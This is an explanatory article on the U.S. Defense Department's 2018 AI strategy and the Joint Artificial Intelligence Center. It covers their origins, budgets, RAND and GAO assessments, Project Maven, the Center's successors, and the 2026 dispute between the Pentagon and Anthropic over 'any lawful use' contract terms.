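# The U.S. Defense Department's 2018 AI Strategy and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

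## How the 2018 strategy and the Joint AI Center came about

The 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy was the first plan by the U.S. Department of Defense for using artificial intelligence (AI) throughout its work, from drone surveillance to the supply of spare parts. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, or the Center) was the office that was to carry the plan out. Both date from June 2018, and they belong together: the strategy sets the aims, and the Center is the one body with the job of pursuing all of them. The strategy itself is classified. What the public can read is a 17-page summary, which the Department released on 12 February 2019. The Center lasted until 2022, when the Department folded it into a larger office. (Since a 2025 executive order the Trump administration has called the Department the Department of War, though Congress has not changed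 the legal name.)

### What led up to June 2018

The idea of a central AI office came from outside advisers. In March 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board and invited fifteen people from companies and universities to join it. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chaired the board. It first met on 5 October 2016 and discussed eleven interim recommendations with Carter (Pellerin 2016, *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations*). According to *JAIC*, a short note by the AI governance research group GovAI, the board's first recommendations that month included a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf 2020), a RAND Corporation study commissioned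 by the Joint AI Center itself, quotes the proposal at length. The board likened the new organization to the institutions that had kept the United States ahead in nuclear weapons. It wanted the organization to coordinate research, stay in touch with private and university laboratories, and teach the rest of the Department what the technology meant for defense.

Before the center existed, the Department tried machine learning on a single problem, which was that drones were sending back far more video than analysts could keep up with. On 26 April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven to address it. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), he complained that the Department had taken only "tentative steps" and asked it to move much faster. Maven's first task was to automate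 part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organize people to label footage, build or buy algorithms that detect and classify objects and alert an analyst to them, find the computing power to run the algorithms, and fit the results into existing military programs in 90-day sprints. It reported monthly to the deputy secretary. Work also told the team to consolidate other AI projects in defense intelligence, but its remit did not cover the rest of the Department.

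The wider motive came from the 2018 National Defense Strategy, in which Defense Secretary Jim Mattis put rivalry with China and Russia first. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that December, the Department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy (2018), quoted the strategy's forecast that AI would change society and eventually "the character of war". He warned that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI threatened to erode American advantages. The AI strategy, which went to Congress as an annex to the National Defense Strategy, reflects the same worry about rivals throughout.

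By the spring of 2018 the Department was also having trouble counting its own AI projects, a more mundane reason for a central office. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported a contractor's account that officials had believed they were funding 38 AI programs until an audit found 593. In April, Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave Congress a figure of 592. He doubted that all of them belonged in a single hub. Mattis had confirmed a few days earlier that the Department was considering one.

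### The memo of 27 June 2018

Patrick Shanahan, who had succeeded Work as deputy secretary, ordered the Center's creation on 27 June 2018. He gave it three goals: to speed up the delivery of AI that people in the field could use, to spread the effect of AI across the whole Department, and to "synchronize" AI work among the components (the military services, combatant commands, defense agencies and other major parts of the Department). The Center's director would report to Deasy. According to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), Deasy had come from JPMorgan Chase only a few weeks before and was already managing the Department's large cloud computing contract.

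The board had asked for a center of applied research. Patrick Shanahan instead gave the Center the job of getting AI into use and left the development of new AI technology with Griffin. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, read the memo that week and found it unclear how the Center would relate to Griffin's office.

Deasy had 30 days to consult the components and return with a list of National Mission Initiatives, large AI projects on urgent problems that several components share. He also had to give Patrick Shanahan a funding plan for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 and an estimate of the staff he needed. The first initiatives were to begin within 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* gave the 90-day deadline as 27 September, three days before the fiscal year ended, and noted that shifting 2018 money to the Center might need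 Congress's approval. Project Maven was to be on the list and to move under the Center. Google was then pulling out of Maven after its employees protested. The Center's other duties, according to the law firm Covington's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (National Law Review, 2018), were to provide a common foundation of tools and data, form partnerships with industry, and develop a framework of standards for building AI.

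In the defense authorization act of 13 August 2018, which the Department of Defense cites in a later review of the Center, Congress required the secretary of defense to name a senior official to coordinate the development of AI and its move into operations. The Center had by then existed, at least on paper, for six weeks, and its leaders borrowed some of the law's language to describe their mission.

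The Center had no director until December 2018, when Lt. Gen. John "Jack" Shanahan of the Air Force took the job. He had run Project Maven since its founding. Jack Shanahan is not related to Patrick Shanahan, the civilian official who ordered the Center's creation. On 11 December Deasy told the House subcommittee that the Center was "up and running and open for business". Tarraf and fellow RAND researchers, who began their study the same month, found a new director, a deputy, and a small staff, mostly officers on loan from their services for six months.

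### What "coordinate" meant

In the memo, Patrick Shanahan told components to "initially coordinate each AI initiative that totals more than $15 million annually" with the Center so that the whole Department would benefit from the work. The Department was to review the threshold every year. The rule has caused a good deal of confusion.

If the Army had an AI project costing $20 million a year, it had to bring the project to the Center, whose staff could then press for shared software tools, common ways of handling data and rigorous testing. The Army kept the budget and management. It had no such duty for a $10 million project. The memo "highly encouraged" components to work with the Center on any new AI initiative, but they were free to decline. Both projects would presumably have appeared in the accounting of AI initiatives that the Center's director had to keep, since Patrick Shanahan set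 no minimum size for it. For comparison, Google's first contract for Project Maven was worth $9 million.

Several press accounts suggest that the Center could have stopped the $20 million project. Breaking Defense described the Center as having "oversight over almost all" of the services' and agencies' AI efforts. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that projects above the threshold would first need to be "vetted" by the Center. Military Times, however, reported that they would be coordinated with the services, and left out the Center. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the Center was responsible for overseeing "hundreds" of programs above $15 million, which doesn't fit the article's own figures. The article projects that the Department will spend $1.7 billion on AI over five years, or $340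 million a year, which would pay for at most 22 such programs. Even if the $15 million is a program's cost over all five years, the total would pay for at most 113.

The Center could not control the components' projects. The memo's paragraph on the $15 million rule calls for coordination and an accounting, but it gives the Center no power to approve a project, withhold its money or shut it down. Deasy said in his December testimony that coordination "does not mean that JAIC will control the execution of these projects" or their funding. Jack Shanahan (2019) repeated the point almost word for word the following March in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Several people inside the Department later told Tarraf and the RAND team that the Center could neither direct investments nor halt programs that strayed from the strategy. It could ask, advise and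 offer useful tools, and both Deasy and Shanahan expected it to take a larger role in the components' programs later, "when properly resourced".

The rule also had no settled definition of an AI initiative. The RAND team could not establish who decided what counted as one, or whether different components decided in the same way. A $20 million logistics program that used some machine learning might or might not have qualified.

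### The argument of the public summary

The summary appeared eight months after the memo and one day after President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. The summary defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human ...", giving examples such as recognizing patterns, learning from experience and making predictions. This definition is easy to understand but of little help in applying the $15 million rule. Tarraf and colleagues thought definitions of this kind served no practical purpose, because officials cannot use them to separate AI spending from other spending. Congress's definition in the 2018 law was somewhat more concrete. It covered systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and systems that improve as they take in data.

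The case for adopting AI is short. China and Russia are investing heavily in it for military purposes, their investments threaten American advantages, and the United States and its allies must therefore adopt it too. The Department lists four costs of failing to do so:

- military systems too outdated to defend the country;
- weaker ties among allies and partners;
- less access to markets, and with it a lower standard of living;
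- growing pressure on societies built on individual freedom.

The summary calls these costs "clear" but gives no figures for them. The first cost follows fairly directly from the point about rivals, but the summary doesn't fully explain how the others would come about. For example, it is hard to see from the text alone how slow adoption of AI by the military would reduce American access to markets.

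The Department also expects AI to reduce risk to troops, improve equipment maintenance, strengthen the cyber defense of power grids and banks, reduce clerical work, and lower civilian casualties by making assessments more accurate. Throughout the strategy, it promises to use AI to "empower, not replace" the people who serve.

Five lines of approach follow from this:

- Deliver AI for key missions, for example by predicting when aircraft parts will fail.
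- Scale AI across the Department through a common foundation of shared data, tools and cloud services, so that units far from headquarters can run their own experiments.
- Build a workforce that understands AI, through training and recruitment.
- Work with companies, universities and allies.
- Lead in military ethics and AI safety.

Four of these have their own chapters later in the document, but scaling does not, and nearly all the detail about it is in the two pages on the Center. The Center's staff would run the first projects, learn from them, and turn the lessons into tools and processes that every component could reuse. Scaling therefore depended on an office that could not compel anyone to take part. Tarraf and colleagues also found no baselines or metrics in the summary, so a reader could not tell how far the Department had to go or when it would have met its goals.

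Much less is known about the classified original. Patrick Shanahan approved it in June 2018, and the Department sent it to Congress that month. Deasy described it as an "integrated set of decisions" on how to harness AI. According to his testimony, it divided projects into National Mission Initiatives and smaller Component Mission Initiatives, each belonging to one component. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares each version with the elements that a comprehensive strategy should have. A broader strategy on data, analytics and AI superseded the 2018 one in November 2023, according to GAO.

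### First reactions

The National Security Institute (2019) at George Mason University asked specialists for comment the day after the release, and most of them liked the strategy. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, pointed to the pilot projects already under way and expected results in the short term. Adam Pearlman, a former lawyer at the Department, welcomed the attention to private partners. He noted that the five most valuable technology companies were together worth more than three times the defense budget and held the data that a leading AI system would need. Lewis also approved, telling Axios in *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* that the Department was taking "a very strong stance" that AI had virtuous uses in war, including reducing civilian casualties.

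The doubts were mostly about whether the Department could work the way it described. Axios compared parts of the summary to a startup's pitch deck and the Department to an "enormous, slow-moving beast". Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saw a tension between the rapid experiments the Department wanted from units in the field and the slow work of drafting ethical principles, which it had promised but not yet produced. Bryson Bort, a security entrepreneur and fellow of the National Security Institute, made much the same point and added that the Department's contracting, culture and technology had made agile development difficult in the past. He expected the early successes to come in logistics and maintenance.

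The Center for Public Integrity was the most critical. It objected in an article that the Department portrayed AI adoption "in solely positive terms" and promised to use AI only when safe without defining precisely what safe meant. The second objection is stronger than the first. In the summary, the Department does warn that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error", and it commits to research on accidents, hacking and bias, but it sets no standard that a system must meet before use.

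Hours before the release, Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told reporters that Russia and China were already ahead of the United States in AI, and then said that other things needed to be done first. Neither the summary nor the president's executive order proposed new money. The Center had received less than $90 million by then, and Deasy told reporters that its real growth would come in its second year.

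## How the Center was to spread AI across the Department, and how far it got

The Center could not order components to adopt AI, so it had to make adoption easy.

### The intended path

In the public summary, the Department of Defense describes a route from single projects to general use. It comes to about six steps:

1. The Center and teams from the components choose a pressing problem on which AI can show its worth early.
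2. A team builds a prototype, often with a company or university. In a National Mission Initiative, the Center's staff do this alongside specialists who rotate in from across the Department. In a Component Mission Initiative, the component runs the project and the Center helps to shape it and speed it up.
3. The Center turns what the team learned about data, testing and cybersecurity into procedures that other projects can repeat.
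4. The Center puts data, reusable tools and cloud services on a shared platform, which it named the Joint Common Foundation.
5. Components build systems of their own on the platform, while the Center guides training and advises on partners.
6. The Center helps components to check, improve and maintain those systems once they are in use.

The Department wanted to provide tools centrally because they are expensive and most projects need much the same ones. GAO noted that without a common platform, every program had to build its own infrastructure from scratch. The Department wanted experiments to be local because it expected the best ideas to come from users "in contexts far removed from centralized offices and laboratories". A mechanic knows which faults recur and an analyst knows which hours of video aren't worth watching, but neither can set up a secure cloud environment to test an idea.

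This division of labor is sensible, but it depends on components putting their data on the shared platform and using it, which the Center could only encourage. As late as 2022, GAO found that the Department had not decided which organizations would have to use the platform.

### An example: predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance was among the Center's first National Mission Initiatives. It aims to use data to predict when a part will fail, so that mechanics can stock the right spare and replace the part beforehand. In the summary, the Department reported that the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for bringing in commercial technology, were already working with the Center on prototypes. It named the E-3 radar plane, the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Bradley armored vehicle as equipment that might benefit. In 2019 the Center also started a predictive maintenance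 project with Special Operations Command, according to Tarraf and the RAND team.

By June 2021 the Center had six mission initiatives, and the one for logistics included a project on aircraft overhauls. An aircraft in scheduled major maintenance sometimes needs much more work than planned, which keeps it away from its unit for longer. The team trained models on old maintenance records to predict which overhauls would run long. Planners could presumably use these predictions to order parts early or stagger the overhauls.

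The team demonstrated its first model on 11 February 2021. GAO's account of the project ends there, at the second of the six steps. It includes no error rate or estimate of the time saved, so we can't tell from the audit whether any unit came to rely on the model.

### Money, rank and training

The Center's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. The 2021 budget was about a third of the $841 million the Department requested for AI development that year, but GAO warns that this request leaves out some of the Department's AI spending, so the Center's true share was smaller. The staff also grew, to 75 positions for fiscal year 2020. Tarraf and the RAND team said they had no basis for judging whether the Center had enough money. They worried more about how long the money would last, because their industry interviewees thought that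 changing a large organization took several years of committed funding.

At first the Center's director reported to the Department's chief information officer. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress had the director report to the deputy secretary of defense for two years and gave the Center some contracting authority. Unlike the Center, the deputy secretary could give orders to components. In September 2021 the deputy secretary used that power to authorize the Center's director to find, obtain and reuse the components' data and models. This addressed part of the platform's weakness, but it came three years after the Center was founded and less than three months before the deputy secretary ordered a successor to it.

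By then the Center was building less AI of its own. GAO says it shifted toward giving other organizations technical services, advice and help with buying. Under a June 2021 initiative, the Center was also to send teams of data and AI specialists to the combatant commands to help them move AI out of the laboratory.

The Department planned to teach AI through online courses, e-books and classes led by outside experts. Senior leaders would learn what AI could do and how to fund it, mid-level leaders how to run AI projects, and technical staff how to work with the technology. In 2020 the Center and the chief information officer issued an AI education strategy that Congress had required. It included a curriculum to give service members in relevant jobs a basic knowledge of AI. RAND's interviews in 2019 had found that the Department had no clear way to develop its AI specialists or even keep track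 of them. Interviewees also complained of slow hiring and of salaries that could not match the private sector's, Breaking Defense reported.

### RAND's diagnosis

Congress had required the official in charge of the Department's AI work to produce a study of the subject, and Jack Shanahan, the Center's director, gave the job to RAND. Between April and August 2019 the RAND team interviewed 59 people in the Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The team also wrote six historical case studies and analyzed the Department's AI spending in an annex that is not public. They asked how well placed the Department was to build or buy AI, test it, bring it into use and maintain it on a large scale, and they looked at six dimensions:

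- organization, meaning strategy, authority and resources;
- advancement, meaning research, prototypes and testing;
- adoption, meaning buying, fielding and upkeep;
- innovation, both inside the Department and brought in from outside;
- data;
- talent.

The RAND team found the Department "significantly challenged" in all six. Under organization, they criticized the strategy's lack of baselines and metrics and the Department's failure to give the Center the visibility, authority and resources its job required. The visibility problem was that people inside and outside the Department did not understand what the Center was for or how it related to the services. Some interviewees wanted a library of good practice, while others wanted an agency reporting to the secretary. The confusion, the team wrote, "might not be entirely on the part of the audience." They thought the mission of scaling AI was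 too vague to plan around, and recommended a five-year plan with precise goals and yearly measures.

Several of the other findings describe obstacles to the six steps. The Center was to collect lessons from projects, but people building AI in one part of the Department had few regular ways to talk to those in another, or to the people who would use their systems. It was also to supply shared data, but much of that data did not exist, and people often could not trace, obtain or combine the data that did.

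Breaking Defense pointed out that the Center's own director had hired RAND, whose main recommendation was to strengthen the Center. That is a reason for caution, but the findings hold up reasonably well, since GAO, which the Center had not hired, later reported similar problems with roles, data sharing and measures of progress. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, welcomed the study as a "thorough and thoughtful critique". The bolder of RAND's two options for reform would have given the Center legal power over the services' AI budgets and staff. Congress later did much less, changing the reporting line so that the Center had a more powerful boss.

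RAND also forecast when AI would be in use at scale. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short version of the study, put years on the forecast, counting from 2019 and assuming sustained investment:

- up to five years for enterprise AI, such as software to manage health records at military hospitals;
- five to ten years for most mission-support AI, such as Project Maven's analysis of drone video;
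- more than ten years for most operational AI, which is AI built into weapon systems.

Applications take longer to arrive when their surroundings are harder to control, computing power is scarcer, the pace is faster, and the consequences of failure are worse. Some applications were expected to arrive sooner.

### GAO's audit

When GAO published its audit in March 2022, most of the services had their own AI plans, and the Department had added others on governance, data, education and digital modernization. GAO checked the 2018 strategy and, separately, nine of these plans for ten elements that a complete strategy should contain.

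| | 2018 strategy | Nine plans: full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Goals and objectives | Full | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Partial | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources and investments | Partial | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Roles and coordination | Partial | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside factors | Partial | 0 | 3 | 6 |
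| Ethical values | Full | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | Full | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk | Partial | 0 | 4 | 5 |

GAO scored the classified strategy and its public summary as one document and found milestones and measures for some activities. The RAND team found no measures of progress, perhaps because they relied on the summary, which they cite for their finding on baselines. The classified strategy probably contains a few such measures.

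GAO didn't require much for full marks. It counted ethics as fully covered because the strategy makes ethics one of its main aims, which doesn't show whether anyone followed through. The Department discussed resources only in general terms and didn't specify the staff, technology or contracts it would need. It also listed risks without explaining how it would reduce them. An official at the Center told the auditors that nobody had decided on the resources when the strategy came out. A Navy official said that the Navy had too few AI systems in use to have data on their risks, and that some of the actions in its plan were proposals that it never carried out.

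The auditors also surveyed 61 people at 39 organizations between June and October 2021, and 54 replied. The respondents described 101 working relationships with the Center, 49 percent of which involved collaboration only to "a little" or "some" extent. Respondents from 20 organizations complained that roles and responsibilities were unclear. Only 24 percent used the definition of AI from the Department's strategy, while half used one that Congress had since enacted. By then the Center had inventoried 685 budget accounts that included AI, but the inventory left out classified work and could not be used to calculate the Department's total spending on AI.

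The Center began work on the Joint Common Foundation in 2019 and opened it for unclassified work in March 2021 to anyone with a Department identity card. Twelve of the 39 organizations named it among their most important joint activities with the Center, which suggests demand. But the cancellation of a large cloud contract, budget problems and the pandemic had slowed the project. The Center had no date for completing it, had missed its own August 2021 deadline for a plan with milestones, and was still finding users mostly by word of mouth. Some services already had their own platforms.

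The Department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, which included calls for complete strategies, performance measures, a plan for the Joint Common Foundation and a written definition of who was responsible for what.

### What replaced the Center

The Center was already due to be replaced when the audit appeared. On 8 December 2021 the deputy secretary had ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over from the Center in 2022. The new office also took in the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists.

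In November 2023 the CDAO replaced the 2018 strategy with one for data, analytics and AI, in which it listed desired outcomes and promised performance indicators. In guidance from March 2024, it added a yearly review and a process for setting the indicators. These steps, along with a common glossary and a plan for tracking AI investments, were enough for GAO to close six of its seven recommendations. For the most part, GAO was checking that the Department had written the right documents and procedures. Another audit would be needed to find out whether the indicators measure anything useful.

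GAO marked its recommendation on the Joint Common Foundation as implemented even though the Department had abandoned the platform, which was central to the 2018 plan. GAO had asked for a plan to develop the platform and bring in users. By January 2023, less than two years after the platform opened, officials had merged its key parts into Advana, the Department's data analytics system. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the Department had discontinued support for the platform and adopted alternatives, which GAO accepted.

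The Department has not yet met GAO's request for defined roles. The CDAO published its charter in November 2024, but not the directive meant to set out each component's responsibilities. In August 2025 the Department moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, bringing together the use and development of AI, which Patrick Shanahan had kept apart in 2018. The charter and the directive then needed rewriting, and officials now expect to finish them by April 2027, five years after the audit.

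In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's head, Cameron Stanley, announced that its programs would continue without interruption (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office's website now names only two officials, and spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, its best-known program, so who does what in the office is now partly unclear to the public too.

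### Mass use, and who deserves the credit

AI did spread through the Department while these offices came and went. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Department's staff access to commercial chatbots, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by the following June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026 it had more than 2 million in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure for its heaviest users. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, so that figure can't be compared directly with Graham's weekly one. None of these figures measures whether the platform improved its users' work.

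The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct operations. A five-year contract in 2024 was to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, an official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Department's AI chief estimated that it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

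RAND's forecast looks fairly accurate so far. Maven reached this scale seven years after the study, in the middle of the range forecast for mission-support AI. GenAI.mil arrived about a year later than forecast for enterprise AI, though it uses a kind of technology the RAND team did not have in mind in 2019.

Very little of this use goes back to the Center directly. Project Maven began a year before the Center, and although it was to move there under Patrick Shanahan's memo, GAO still described it in 2022 as a project of the under secretary for intelligence. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that the Department was dividing Maven up that October and that an official blamed Congress for delays. If anything, Maven influenced the Center, which took its first director from the project and drew on Maven's lessons for its early work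 on disaster relief. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini models three years after the Center closed and three months after the CDAO confirmed the end of the Joint Common Foundation.

The tools that eventually caught on came from Google and Palantir, so the Center deserves more credit for the way AI is being spread across the Department than for the tools themselves. Its successor leads the rollout, and the approach of giving everyone central tools and letting them find their own uses is recognizably the 2018 plan. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since the services might well have bought the same products without a central office.

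## Working with companies, universities and allies

From the start, the Department expected to depend on outsiders for much of its AI. In the public summary, the Department of Defense acknowledged that American companies and universities were "at the forefront of modern AI advances". It therefore had to win over people who had plenty of other customers and, in some cases, objections to military work. It made promises to several groups:

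- **Open missions.** The Department would work with companies and universities on problems that matter to civilians too, such as wildfires, hurricanes and earthquakes, and would contribute data and expertise. It expected these projects to help train thousands of AI experts for public service within a decade.
- **Universities.** Researchers would get stable, longer-term funding, so that the best of them would take up defense problems and keep teaching. The Department would also encourage regional clusters of AI companies and institutions.
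- **Industry.** The Department would speed up contracting, cut paperwork and open a single online portal listing contacts and topics of interest.
- **Allies.** They would exchange staff with the Department, plan investments with it and develop AI together.
- **Open source.** The Department would share data, research and technology with the communities that write freely available software.

The Department had some experience to support its promise to industry. Its Defense Innovation Unit had awarded nearly 100 prototype contracts since 2016, typically in less than 90 days. But the Department attached no budget to any of these promises. It also did not discuss what would happen if a supplier was willing to work with the military but objected to a particular use, although it had already lost one supplier over such an objection before the summary appeared.

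### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in 2017, supplying software to help detect objects such as vehicles in drone video. Most of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories argued that the software could contribute to killing even if Google never operated a drone, and that the company could not transfer its moral responsibility to a customer. They also feared damage to Google's reputation with users and recruits.

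Google's managers replied that the work was "non-offensive". The software flagged images for a person to review, and it was meant to save lives and spare analysts tedious work. Bob Work, who had founded Maven, said that better analysis could protect troops and civilians. He also thought it inconsistent for Google to refuse this work while opening an AI research center in China, whose military might benefit from the results.

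The managers' reply doesn't really answer the employees' objection, since commanders can use what analysts find in drone video to decide whom to strike. But the employees' argument would rule out most intelligence work, including work that helps commanders avoid harming civilians.

On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew its Project Maven contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

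Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint AI Center less than four weeks after Google's decision. The Department mentions neither Google nor Maven in the summary, so the dispute's influence can only be inferred, but it seems considerable. The Department's first promise to partners is open missions, and its example is disaster relief, which an engineer who had signed the letter could have worked on in good conscience. The Department addresses the same audience when it promises to consult companies and academics on ethics. Jack Shanahan, who was running Maven during the protest, later said that the Department and Google had both explained the project too little and let others define it. He thought it was better to have the dispute then than during a crisis.

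### What the Center did with its partners

Disaster relief was one of the Center's first National Mission Initiatives. One of its tools traced the edges of wildfires in video from aircraft to give ground crews more current maps. The Center also backed xView2, a 2019 competition run by the Defense Innovation Unit. Entrants wrote software to compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. The organizers released labels for more than 850,000 buildings, and responders used models from the competition after fires in Australia and California. The competition used public data and was open to outsiders, which came close to the open mission the Department had described. It is unclear how much time or property the tools saved.

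The Center soon shifted toward combat uses of AI. In May 2020 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order on the Center's behalf, with a ceiling of $800 million. The firm was to support the Center's new warfighting initiative by preparing data, developing AI products and fitting them into existing military systems. The ceiling did not commit the Center to spending that much, and reaching it would have taken an average of $160 million a year, well over half of the Center's 2021 budget. Booz Allen was an established government contractor, not one of the startups the Department had hoped to attract.

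The Center needed the General Services Administration because it could not sign such contracts itself. Jack Shanahan argued in 2020 that it should have its own contracting authority, since borrowing other agencies' authority and staff was too slow for a technology that changed quickly. Congress granted limited authority in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, letting the Center's director use up to $75 million a year for new contracts through fiscal year 2025. That was about a quarter of the Center's 2021 budget, so the Center would still need other agencies for its largest purchases.

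The Center's main project with allies was the AI Partnership for Defense, launched in September 2020 with defense officials from twelve other countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the following year. Members compared their approaches to ethical principles, data and training, and issued joint statements. This was useful groundwork but fell well short of the joint development promised in 2018.

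### The "any lawful use" clause

The big AI companies eventually agreed to work with the military. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. That July the Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute since then has been over who decides how the military may use the models it buys.

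AI companies normally require customers to accept a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar term for other agencies. It would require contractors to license their AI systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

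Under such a clause, only the law and the Department's own rules limit its use of a model. Suppose a company forbids customers to use its model to track large numbers of Americans, but the law lets the Department buy their location data. The clause would let the Department analyze that data with the model despite the company's ban. The law also leaves much about weapons undecided. The Department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Department's use of AI models or their reliability.

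### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already an important supplier when the Department demanded these terms. Intelligence and defense agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that Claude became part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. The Department's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

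The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's chatbot platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential.

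The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defense. xAI had already accepted the Department's terms, according to a source cited in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal as the talks with Anthropic broke down.

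The government argues that this is a matter of accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers have any say over a company's terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael also worried about depending on a single supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders' alarm when they realized how hard it would be to lose access to Claude.

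Amodei did not dispute that the government makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic knew how its models failed, and that the models were not reliable enough for lethal weapons without human control. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In his view, a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer may go elsewhere. He repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another company.

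Evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down, so the fear that the company could interfere in the middle of an operation is not well supported. Its limits were only contractual. The worry about exceptions is more serious, since a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers in an emergency. But the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted the Department in practice, and the Department's main reason to resist them was the precedent they would set for other suppliers.

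Some outsiders thought neither side should set the limits. The signatories of a letter covered in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) wrote that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to protect their constitutional rights, and that protecting them was "Congress's job". They asked lawmakers to call Hegseth to testify and to require regular reports on the use of AI in classified systems.

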